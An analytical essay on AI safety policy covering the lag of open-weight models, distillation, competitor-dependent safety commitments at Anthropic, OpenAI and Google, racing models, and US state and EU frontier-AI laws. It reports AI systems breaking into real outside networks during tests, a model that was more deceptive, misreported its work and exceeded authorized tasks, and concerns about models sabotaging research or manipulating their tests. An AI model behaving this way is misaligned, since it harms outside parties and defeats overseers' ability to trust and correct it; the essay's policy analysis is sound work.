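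Not everybody can run the best open-weight models at home. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes one, Kimi K3, that takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight high-end chips. In a September comparison, the best open model that fitted on a single chip scored 23 points below the leader. A criminal can rent computers or pay a hosting company, but each extra step is another point where somebody may notice, and some people give up. Safeguards on the most popular models probably stop some careless or impatient criminals even when an unguarded alternative exists.

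An open-weight model is usually worse than the best closed models of its day, so a criminal who turns to one gets abilities that the leading models had some months earlier. Safeguards against misuse are therefore weakest-link measures with a delay, and their value depends on how long the delay is.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The newest estimate is that open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months in general ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until a better open-weight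 model appears, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. Labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag longer.

The lag is longer in hacking. In mid-2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on short hacking tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the leading closed models. They cautioned that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

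The measured gap between models depends heavily on the test. In Z.ai's results, reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat two of the leading American models at finding known vulnerabilities but trailed them at building working attacks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers can train on the public questions. Six months is a reasonable working estimate of the lag in hacking, but AISI warned that its measurements don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

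### Distillation

The lag is so short partly because of *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Leading American companies use more than half of their computing power on techniques related to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and learns from what works. A follower can skip much of that computation by collecting the leader's answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a study in which a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after it was trained on 800,000 examples from a more powerful model. Anthropic found that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

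Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that China's lag behind America in AI, which researchers put at three to six months, could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the lag is six to seven months now and would be 13 to 14 if Chinese companies could not follow closely behind American ones. The longer lag assumes that they would also lose the benefit of borrowed ideas, proven shortcuts and stolen secrets, so blocking distillation alone would add less. Both estimates are guesses about a situation nobody has observed, and several Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress.

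A misuse safeguard doesn't prevent distillation, because a harmless answer about chemistry or programming is still good training material. Releasing a well-guarded model can therefore speed up the arrival of an unguarded one. Anthropic now charges for requests that it refuses as suspected distillation, among other measures, and says it has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. These measures may reduce its revenue by 5 to 7 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that such defenses and tighter chip limits could together widen Chinese models' lag to about nine months.

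Defenses against distillation depend on other developers too. If Anthropic shut out distillers but every other leading company let them in, the distillers would collect answers from those companies instead. OpenAI has also tightened its defenses, but a company that spends part of its revenue on this mostly gives everyone else more time. This is the kind of network externality that leads few companies to adopt a measure.

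### What the delay is worth

Suppose criminals with an unguarded hacking model would carry out ten successful attacks a month. The leading developer blocks them from using its model, and an open-weight model of the same ability appears six months later. The safeguards prevent 60 attacks, after which criminals carry out ten a month using the open-weight model. In general, the protection lasts as long as the lag between the two models.

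The time is more useful if defenders use it to fix vulnerable systems. Suppose they fix a tenth of the remaining ones each month, starting when the guarded model comes out, and attacks fall in proportion. Without safeguards, the criminals would carry out 10 attacks in the first month, 9 in the second, 8.1 in the third and so on, or 100 in total. Safeguards that delay them by *L* months prevent the first *L* months of attacks, which total 100 × (1 − 0.9^*L*).

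| Lag | Vulnerable systems left when criminals get the ability | Attacks prevented, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 |
| 3 months | 73% | 27 |
| 6 months | 53% | 47 |
| 13 months | 25% | 75 |

The lag should be measured from the leader's release to the first unguarded model of equal ability, whether or not that model's weights are open. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the same score on Epoch AI's hacking index in October. If OpenAI had dropped its safeguards, Anthropic's would have delayed attackers by almost no time, and the reverse is also true. The six-month lag depends on all the leading closed developers, and any one of them could end it. It also shrinks if attackers find a way around the safeguards, which Anthropic does not rule out.

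Even open-weight developers can briefly delay public access to a model. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and published the weights after two weeks of testing with them, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In the example, half a month of extra delay would prevent two or three more attacks.

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two closed models, with their safeguards turned off, had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. An earlier OpenAI model had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra was in use by October, so if downloadable models trail closed ones by six or seven months, one could do the same by about May 2027. AISI's network doesn't perfectly replicate a real one, and the tests don't show that the models could evade a capable security team.

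The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants organizations to prepare now by disconnecting services that don't need internet access, keeping tested backups, taking offline any old systems that can't be updated, and fixing vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The centre's Peter Haigh acknowledged that none of this is new. Speed matters because a published fix shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes researchers using GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates.

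Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, thought this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos has the stronger argument for hospitals, but perhaps not for companies with large security teams.

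A delay helps much less against biological weapons, because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and give to people than a software fix, which a company can send to millions of computers overnight. Google makes a similar distinction. It says that defenses against some of these weapons are hard to build, while automated defense and social adaptation can offset some of the harm from a stolen hacking model.

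### Pausing development

If several companies are working toward the same capability, it arrives when the first of them reaches it. Like the height of Anarchia's dyke, the arrival date is a minimum, *T* = min(*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), where *t*ᵢ is the date on which developer *i* reaches the capability. For example, three developers might be due to reach it in months 0, 2 and 6. If only the leader pauses for six months, the capability arrives in month 2, a delay of two months. If the first two both pause for six months, it arrives in month 6.

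The top AI companies are close in capability. On Epoch AI's general index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied at 169, and Google's best model scored 166. A pause by any one of these companies would probably have delayed the frontier very little. While it lasted, though, the pause would still have reduced the risk of accidents with that company's own models.

Anthropic goes further and argues that a lone pause could make the world less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is plausible, but any company in a race has an incentive to believe it. The argument holds only if the remaining developers are clearly less careful than the one that pauses and the lost research is important. Anthropic says the situation has not yet arisen, and that it would strongly consider pausing to make its models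 safer even without assurances about competitors. Its policy also makes some promises conditional on what competitors do.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, applies the same reasoning to countries. He has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over unrestrained Chinese projects. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large that lead would have to be, and none had a clear answer. Qian worries that "get ahead first" will become a permanent excuse not to slow down.

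Today's lag may also be the wrong number to use. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, since followers would have less to copy. In an example from ChinaTalk, Chinese labs gain about six months of progress by following American models. If American companies held each new model back for six more months of testing, Chinese labs would lose about six months of new material to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. This makes a joint delay by American companies more attractive than the simple formula suggests, but it does little to help a company that delays alone, because followers can learn from its competitors.

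### Protecting weights from theft

Every developer has a commercial reason to guard its weights, which may have cost billions of dollars to produce. The public's interest is in preventing misuse, since a terrorist group that steals a model can run it without safeguards, just as if the developer had published the weights. But a thief picks the easiest target, so excellent security at one company does little for the public if another company with an equally capable model has poor security. It also does little once an open-weight model of the same ability is available, because the group can download that model instead.

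Anthropic recommends security that withstands the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights, because a rival that stole a model would still have to follow the regime's rules on using it safely. Developers therefore benefit when others join, because each new member is one fewer potential attacker and can reduce the security the others need.

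How much a developer saves on security when others join the regime depends on who remains outside. Suppose a year's protection costs $50 million against criminals, $150 million against a rival company and $500 million against a hostile state. Defenses strong enough for the state also keep out the rival and the criminals, so a developer facing all three pays $500 million. It still pays $500 million if only the rival joins, $150 million if only the state joins, and $50 million if both join.

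A regime that covered only American companies would therefore save little for a developer worried mainly about foreign intelligence services. The savings would be large if the regime included the governments with the best spies, but those governments are the hardest to bind. Even then, some of the $150 million cost would remain, because companies would still guard their trade secrets against each other.

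### Accidents inside a developer's own systems

So far the harm has come from people who look for the least protected model. Accidents don't depend on anyone looking for such a model, as several in 2026 show.

Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into outsiders' real computer systems. The company had been testing the models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the tests connected to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had also behaved badly, because they discounted signs that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies'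 systems during tests.

In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Because Anthropic controls whether its own tests connect to the internet, this prevents one kind of accident at the company whether or not other developers do the same.

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 1 percent chance of a serious accident in a given year. The chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 percent. It falls to 8.6 percent if one developer eliminates its own risk, and to 4.9 percent if five do. Each developer that acts removes about a tenth of the original danger, whereas nineteen locks in the warehouse prevented nothing.

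A model that sabotages its developer's research could do catastrophic and lasting harm, and one careless company might be enough to cause it. A careful company still removes its own share of the risk, as it does with less serious accidents. Google's framework provides for extra checks on high-risk internal work, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning. Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for signs of trouble from its staff or its models.

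Competition weakens this argument if care is expensive. A developer that spends so much on testing that it loses half its customers to a reckless rival reduces its own accidents but expands the rival's business. But checking whether a test can reach the internet costs very little, so competition is a poor reason to skip it.

The seat belt comparison also fails in one respect. The companies that the models broke into were not the ones running the tests, so a developer bears only part of the harm from its own accidents and may take too little care. That is a reason for a rule, the same one governments have for regulating polluting factories, but the rule would bring benefits as soon as one company complied.

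### Sharing incident reports and marking content

A developer that publishes an account of an accident lets every other developer check for the same mistake. Readers need no special equipment, so publishing is like ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position, if every aircraft already had a receiver. With five developers, each able to learn from the other four, there are 20 possible lessons. If two of them share reports only with each other, they pass on 2 of the 20 lessons. If they publish the reports instead, they pass on 8.

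The publisher gets the bad press but none of this benefit, so a company acting alone has a reason not to publish. Google says it aims to tell governments about models that pose a serious unmitigated risk to the public, and that it may consider telling other organizations. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with some redactions. Confidential exchanges between companies are easier to agree on because each company gets something in return, but they exclude anyone who isn't invited.

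Marking AI-generated images works less well when only one developer does it. A developer can put a hidden signal in the images its model produces, and some governments now require such marks. Suppose 50 of 100 images are AI-generated, and the only developer that marks its output made 15 of them. Anyone with a detector can identify those 15. Of the 85 unmarked images, 35 are AI-generated, so an unmarked image has a 41 percent chance of being AI-generated, compared with 50 percent if no one marked images. If the developers that mark their output made 45 of the 50, the chance falls to 9 percent.

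That calculation applies to people who choose an image generator without thinking about marks. A forger would choose a generator that adds no marks, or alter an open-weight model to stop it adding them, just as scammers route calls over old telephone lines to lose the signature. Widespread marking would help a newspaper sort the ordinary images that readers send in, but a missing mark would be poor evidence that a politically explosive photograph was real.

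## AI company commitments that depend on competitors

A safeguard against misuse loses much of its value to the public once a rival releases an equally capable model without one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have clauses about this case in their safety frameworks. These clauses are *competitor-dependent commitments*, safety promises that change with what other developers do. Some let a company do less when a rival is careless, and others require it to do more when rivals take precautions.

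### Anthropic's rewrite

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic promised not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which meant pausing if the safeguards weren't ready.

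The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The October 2024 version went further and let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act. This clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise was unconditional. Williams and Freund criticize Anthropic for not correcting them.

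On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Its main reason was a collective action problem, because it believes that pausing alone could make the world less safe. Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. Federal policy had turned toward competitiveness and growth. RAND considers the top level of its security scale impossible to reach for now.

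The old policy made the problem with the tests worse by giving Anthropic a reason to interpret the results generously. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have meant very expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, as the table in the last section showed. An appendix to its policy lists three situations in which Anthropic would change its conduct because of what competitors do.

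| Situation | What Anthropic needs evidence of | What it then promises |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor will have one soon | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Careful competitors | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their overall protection, with delays if necessary |
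| Better measure elsewhere | A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. The two promises that include a delay therefore don't cover a model that excels only at hacking or biology.

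Anthropic's promises to delay don't cover the most likely kind of race, in which it is level with a careless rival. It would then have no clear lead, and not all of its competitors would be careful. The condition that all competitors be careful is hard to meet because it requires strong evidence about each one. If five companies were close to a highly capable model, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of giving Anthropic that evidence, all five would do so only about a third of the time (0.8⁵). A single developer that planned to publish its weights would probably keep the condition from being met, because it could not stop users from removing the safeguards.

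Anthropic places some limits on its use of comparisons with competitors. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with oversight powers, must both approve the risk report if a major reason for going ahead with a risky model is that rivals' models are dangerous too. Normally the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide. The report must also compare competitors' safeguards with Anthropic's and describe what the company did to encourage regulation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

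### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI that improves itself. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development as well. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area, on four conditions:

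1. It has rigorously confirmed that this happened.
2. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
3. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

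The second condition restricts cuts to some safeguards more than others. If criminals can already use a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI might reasonably conclude that relaxing its own filters would add little risk. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make accidents inside OpenAI's own systems less harmful, so the condition should block any cut to the safeguards against those accidents.

The fourth condition prevents the simplest race to the bottom. Two companies with this clause could not take turns undercutting each other, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. Both could still weaken their safeguards toward the level of a third company that had none.

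Rivals also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly, because its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. That judgment could favor a release without anyone invoking the adjustment clause, so OpenAI would not have to announce an adjustment. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which reduces this problem if the reasoning includes the comparison with other companies' models.

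OpenAI may change or drop the clause. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, though the company was still working on a framework to codify this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before each new stage of a model's development and stronger evidence of good behavior during training. These changes raise OpenAI's requirements, but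 the company could still keep a clause that lets it lower them.

### Google's comparison with public models

Google considers competitors' safeguards in its ordinary test of whether a risk is acceptable, not in a separate clause. When a model could help people cause severe harm, Google looks at the model's safeguards, the scope of the release, past incidents, and the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. It reasons that if similarly capable models have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk.

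For theft of model weights, Google can accept security below its recommended level if that security at least matches what others apply to similar models, whereas OpenAI has to stay ahead of the rival.

Each company can reason correctly about the risk it adds, and the result can still be bad. Suppose the yearly chance of a disastrous attack is zero if no public model lacks safeguards, 10 percent if one does, and 11 percent if two do. If two companies have released models without safeguards, each can truthfully say that its own adds one point, but restoring safeguards on both would reduce the risk by 11 points. The same is true of two unlocked doors in the warehouse with twenty firms.

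When deciding whether to release AI that could automate AI research, Google considers how well its safeguards work, how the model tends to behave and how serious related incidents have been. It does not consider rivals' models. Leaving them out makes sense here, because a model that might sabotage its developer's research is no safer when a competitor's model might do the same. However, the security rule for these models still allows Google to match its competitors.

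### The theory of racing

Suppose two equally capable companies can each take the time to make a model safe or rush it out. These invented payoffs cover everything the companies care about, including the chance of a disaster.

| | Company B is careful | Company B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company A is careful | 6 for each | 0 for A, 8 for B |
| Company A rushes | 8 for A, 0 for B | 2 for each |

Whatever B does, A gets two more points by rushing. B is in the same position, so both rush and get 2 each, when they could have had 6 each by being careful. If A promises to be careful regardless, B still does better by rushing, and A gets nothing. But if A promises to be careful only as long as B is, and B believes it, then B gets 6 by being careful and 2 by rushing. The best argument for competitor-dependent commitments is that they give the rival a reason to be careful, which an unconditional promise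 does not.

If both companies make conditional promises, the outcome depends on where they start. Two careful companies have no reason to change, and neither do two companies that are rushing while each waits for evidence about the other. OpenAI starts from a high requirement and may lower it after a rival behaves badly, as Anthropic's old policy also allowed. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic now starts from a lower level and promises more only if its rivals are careful or it has a clear lead. Varian's weakest-link model favors the older design of starting high, because two parties in the model reach the best level they can both accept when one moves first and the other can see it.

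*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that help companies cooperate. Four of them correspond to numbers in the table. Cooperation is easier when mutual care is worth more (the 6), when a company loses less by being careful alone (the 0), when it gains less by rushing past a careful rival (the 8), and when mutual rushing is worse (the 2). The fifth factor is trust that the other company will be careful.

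If customers begin to avoid companies that rush, and the payoff of 8 falls to 5, A does better by being careful when it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. If a careful company that loses the race also gets 1 point instead of 0, the likelihood only needs to be above one half. Small changes to the payoffs can therefore make being careful the better choice for companies that trust each other much less.

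*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race between companies that differ in capability. Each company chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so the one with the highest capability minus safety builds a powerful AI first. That AI is safe with probability equal to the winner's *s*. If it is unsafe, everyone gets 0. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much they mind a rival winning.

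Take two companies, with the leader ahead by Δ. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which is then its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore holds back as long as

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ / *e*.

The leader can maintain a safety level of Δ / *e*, where Δ is its lead, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.1 and an *e* of 0.5, its AI has a 20 percent chance of being safe. Doubling the lead doubles that figure, and so does halving *e*. Two companies that are tied choose no safety at all. This is roughly why Anthropic can promise to delay, but only for as long as it has a clear lead.

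Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that companies take more risk when they know more about each other's capabilities. Suppose two companies have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 0.5, all equally likely, and *e* is again 0.5. If neither company knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If both capabilities are public, companies cut their precautions to win when the race is close. The average lead is about 0.17, so the winner's safety level averages only 0.33.

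Evidence about a rival's safeguards should therefore help a company be careful, while evidence that the rival is catching up may make it less careful. Anthropic needs both kinds of evidence to tell which of its three situations applies. The race model exaggerates the danger in one respect, because it assumes a single race with one winner. Real companies release new AI models every few months, and a company that causes a scandal can lose customers before its next release.

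### Objections to the clauses

A commitment that depends on competitors' behavior is weakest when competition is most intense. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is more likely to release models with unacceptable risks now that it has dropped its promise to pause, because breaking that promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. An actual pause would also have been a more credible warning to governments than a risk report in which the company calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies a release.

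The companies also know little about each other. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether one of its three situations applies. Suppose two careful companies review each other four times a year, and in each review the reviewer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the other has become careless. If a company permanently lowers its standards after making this mistake, the chance that both keep their original standards for two years is only 19 percent (0.9¹⁶). With a 2 percent error rate, the chance is 72 percent. OpenAI's requirement to "rigorously confirm" a rival's conduct reduces this kind of error. Google's test does not set a comparable standard of proof.

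One company's change can also prompt changes at others. Many developers modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will weaken their promises and cite Anthropic as the excuse, without adopting its new risk reports. The comparison clauses make this easier, because a large company that relaxes a safeguard lowers the industry standard those clauses refer to.

Karpf (2026) asks in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. He thinks Anthropic is currently winning the race, so its views on when a careful company may go ahead come from the company with the most to gain. Anthropic publishes its reasoning, but it sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outside review of its risk reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

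### The defense

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, has defended it in a blog post. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledges that giving up the implied promise to pause is the biggest change. He stresses how much work Anthropic's existing protections took, argues that the highest security levels are not yet achievable, and doubts that sufficient regulation is likely.

Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's rewrite at first but came to see it more favorably. They reason that Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and paused, and fallen behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise but used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to understate how much risk its models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic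 would pause. They also note that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard.

This defense is convincing about the pause, since a promise protects nobody if nobody expects the company to keep it. But a collective action problem justifies conditions only on measures that depend on other developers, and Anthropic could have promised more measures that don't. Williams and Freund suggest minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval for models above a certain capability, neither of which depends on what a competitor does. Preventing sabotage by its own models doesn't depend on competitors either, but Anthropic guarantees only to report on the risk. It explains that future models may learn to detect and manipulate its tests. That is a good reason not to guarantee a result, but Anthropic could still guarantee a minimum amount of testing and monitoring.

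Williams and Freund also think that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation, because by its own account regulation is the solution.

### Restraint without a promise in return

OpenAI held back models several times in 2026 while its rivals carried on, which no company in the payoff table would do. In July, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 7 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra, an upcoming model that might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold.

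Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring used about 20 percent extra computing power. If progress were proportional to computing power, a company with this overhead across all its work would each year fall about two months behind a rival with equal resources. That is a large delay when the leading companies are nearly level.

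In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there was always a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* called this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

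OpenAI shelved the agent even though no rival had promised to hold anything back in return, so the decision counts against the bleakest version of the racing theory. It is weaker evidence about misuse, because shelving the agent was closer to an own-benefit measure. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI, already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face breach, would have had to answer for any accidents. The wait was also short, since AISI was reporting tests of a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by early December.

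Anthropic's decision earlier in 2026 to limit the release of its Mythos model is a better test, because the danger there was that others would use the model for cyberattacks. Such a safeguard gives only temporary protection, and Anthropic still gave up sales for it. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this behavior for a company with a lead, so the decision is weaker evidence of what a company would do when level with its rivals. Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that it has sometimes done so and sometimes not. He adds that a company which stays at the front to set a good example also encourages everyone else to go faster.

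In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down together. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, but that technical work inside individual companies would not be enough.

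In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower gains in capability across the industry. As a first step, each company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to check whether it follows the safety practices it claims to follow (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). This would address the worst weakness of commitments that depend on competitors, because a company could rely on the evaluators' findings instead of guessing whether a rival follows its safety practices. The evaluators would do best to publish what they learn about safeguards but not how close each company is to its next breakthrough.

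OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly pledged to adopt the evaluators. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. Amodei's second step, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, would need fewer participants than a worldwide agreement. A large enough group could gain even if others stayed out, like the 42 players in helmets in Schelling's league. But companies that agree to slow down together are also agreeing to compete less, and it is unclear whether antitrust enforcers would allow that.

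## Whether and how the law can require these AI measures

Since 2025, governments have been turning some of the developers' voluntary promises into legal duties. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws aimed at the most capable AI models, and the White House has negotiated an agreement with six companies. As with rules for car radios and train controls, the first questions are whom each rule binds and from when.

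### Who has to comply

California acted first, with SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have used it as one. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

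All three states define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting later rounds of training as well as the first. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The strictest EU duties begin at a lower threshold of 10²⁵ calculations, according to CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University.

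| Law | Who has the main duties | In force from | Deadline for reporting a serious incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | January 2026 | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models above 10²⁵ calculations on the EU market | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | 2 days if the incident affects critical infrastructure (under a voluntary code) |

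Both tests can miss dangerous models. A company that relies on distillation could stay under 10²⁶ with a model as good at hacking as one above the line. The revenue test exempts small companies from most of the duties, however capable their models are. In *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies may one day pose a catastrophic risk, and directs a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027.

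### What the laws require

The state laws mostly require disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. It must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. None of the three laws sets a maximum level of risk or prescribes a particular safeguard.

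The companies therefore write their own rules, and the state punishes violations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve published frameworks described conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. A company can lower its risk of a penalty by promising less. New York's fines are also small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the state cut its maximum for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, which is less than a day's revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties. The EU can impose larger fines, up to 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

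Illinois requires an independent audit every year. Neither California nor New York does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the state Senate's version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer can't make payment depend on the findings. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

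Disclosure and audits work no matter how many others adopt them. If Illinois could audit only one company, the public would still learn whether that company keeps its promises. These duties are therefore easy to defend against the complaint that other countries have not adopted them.

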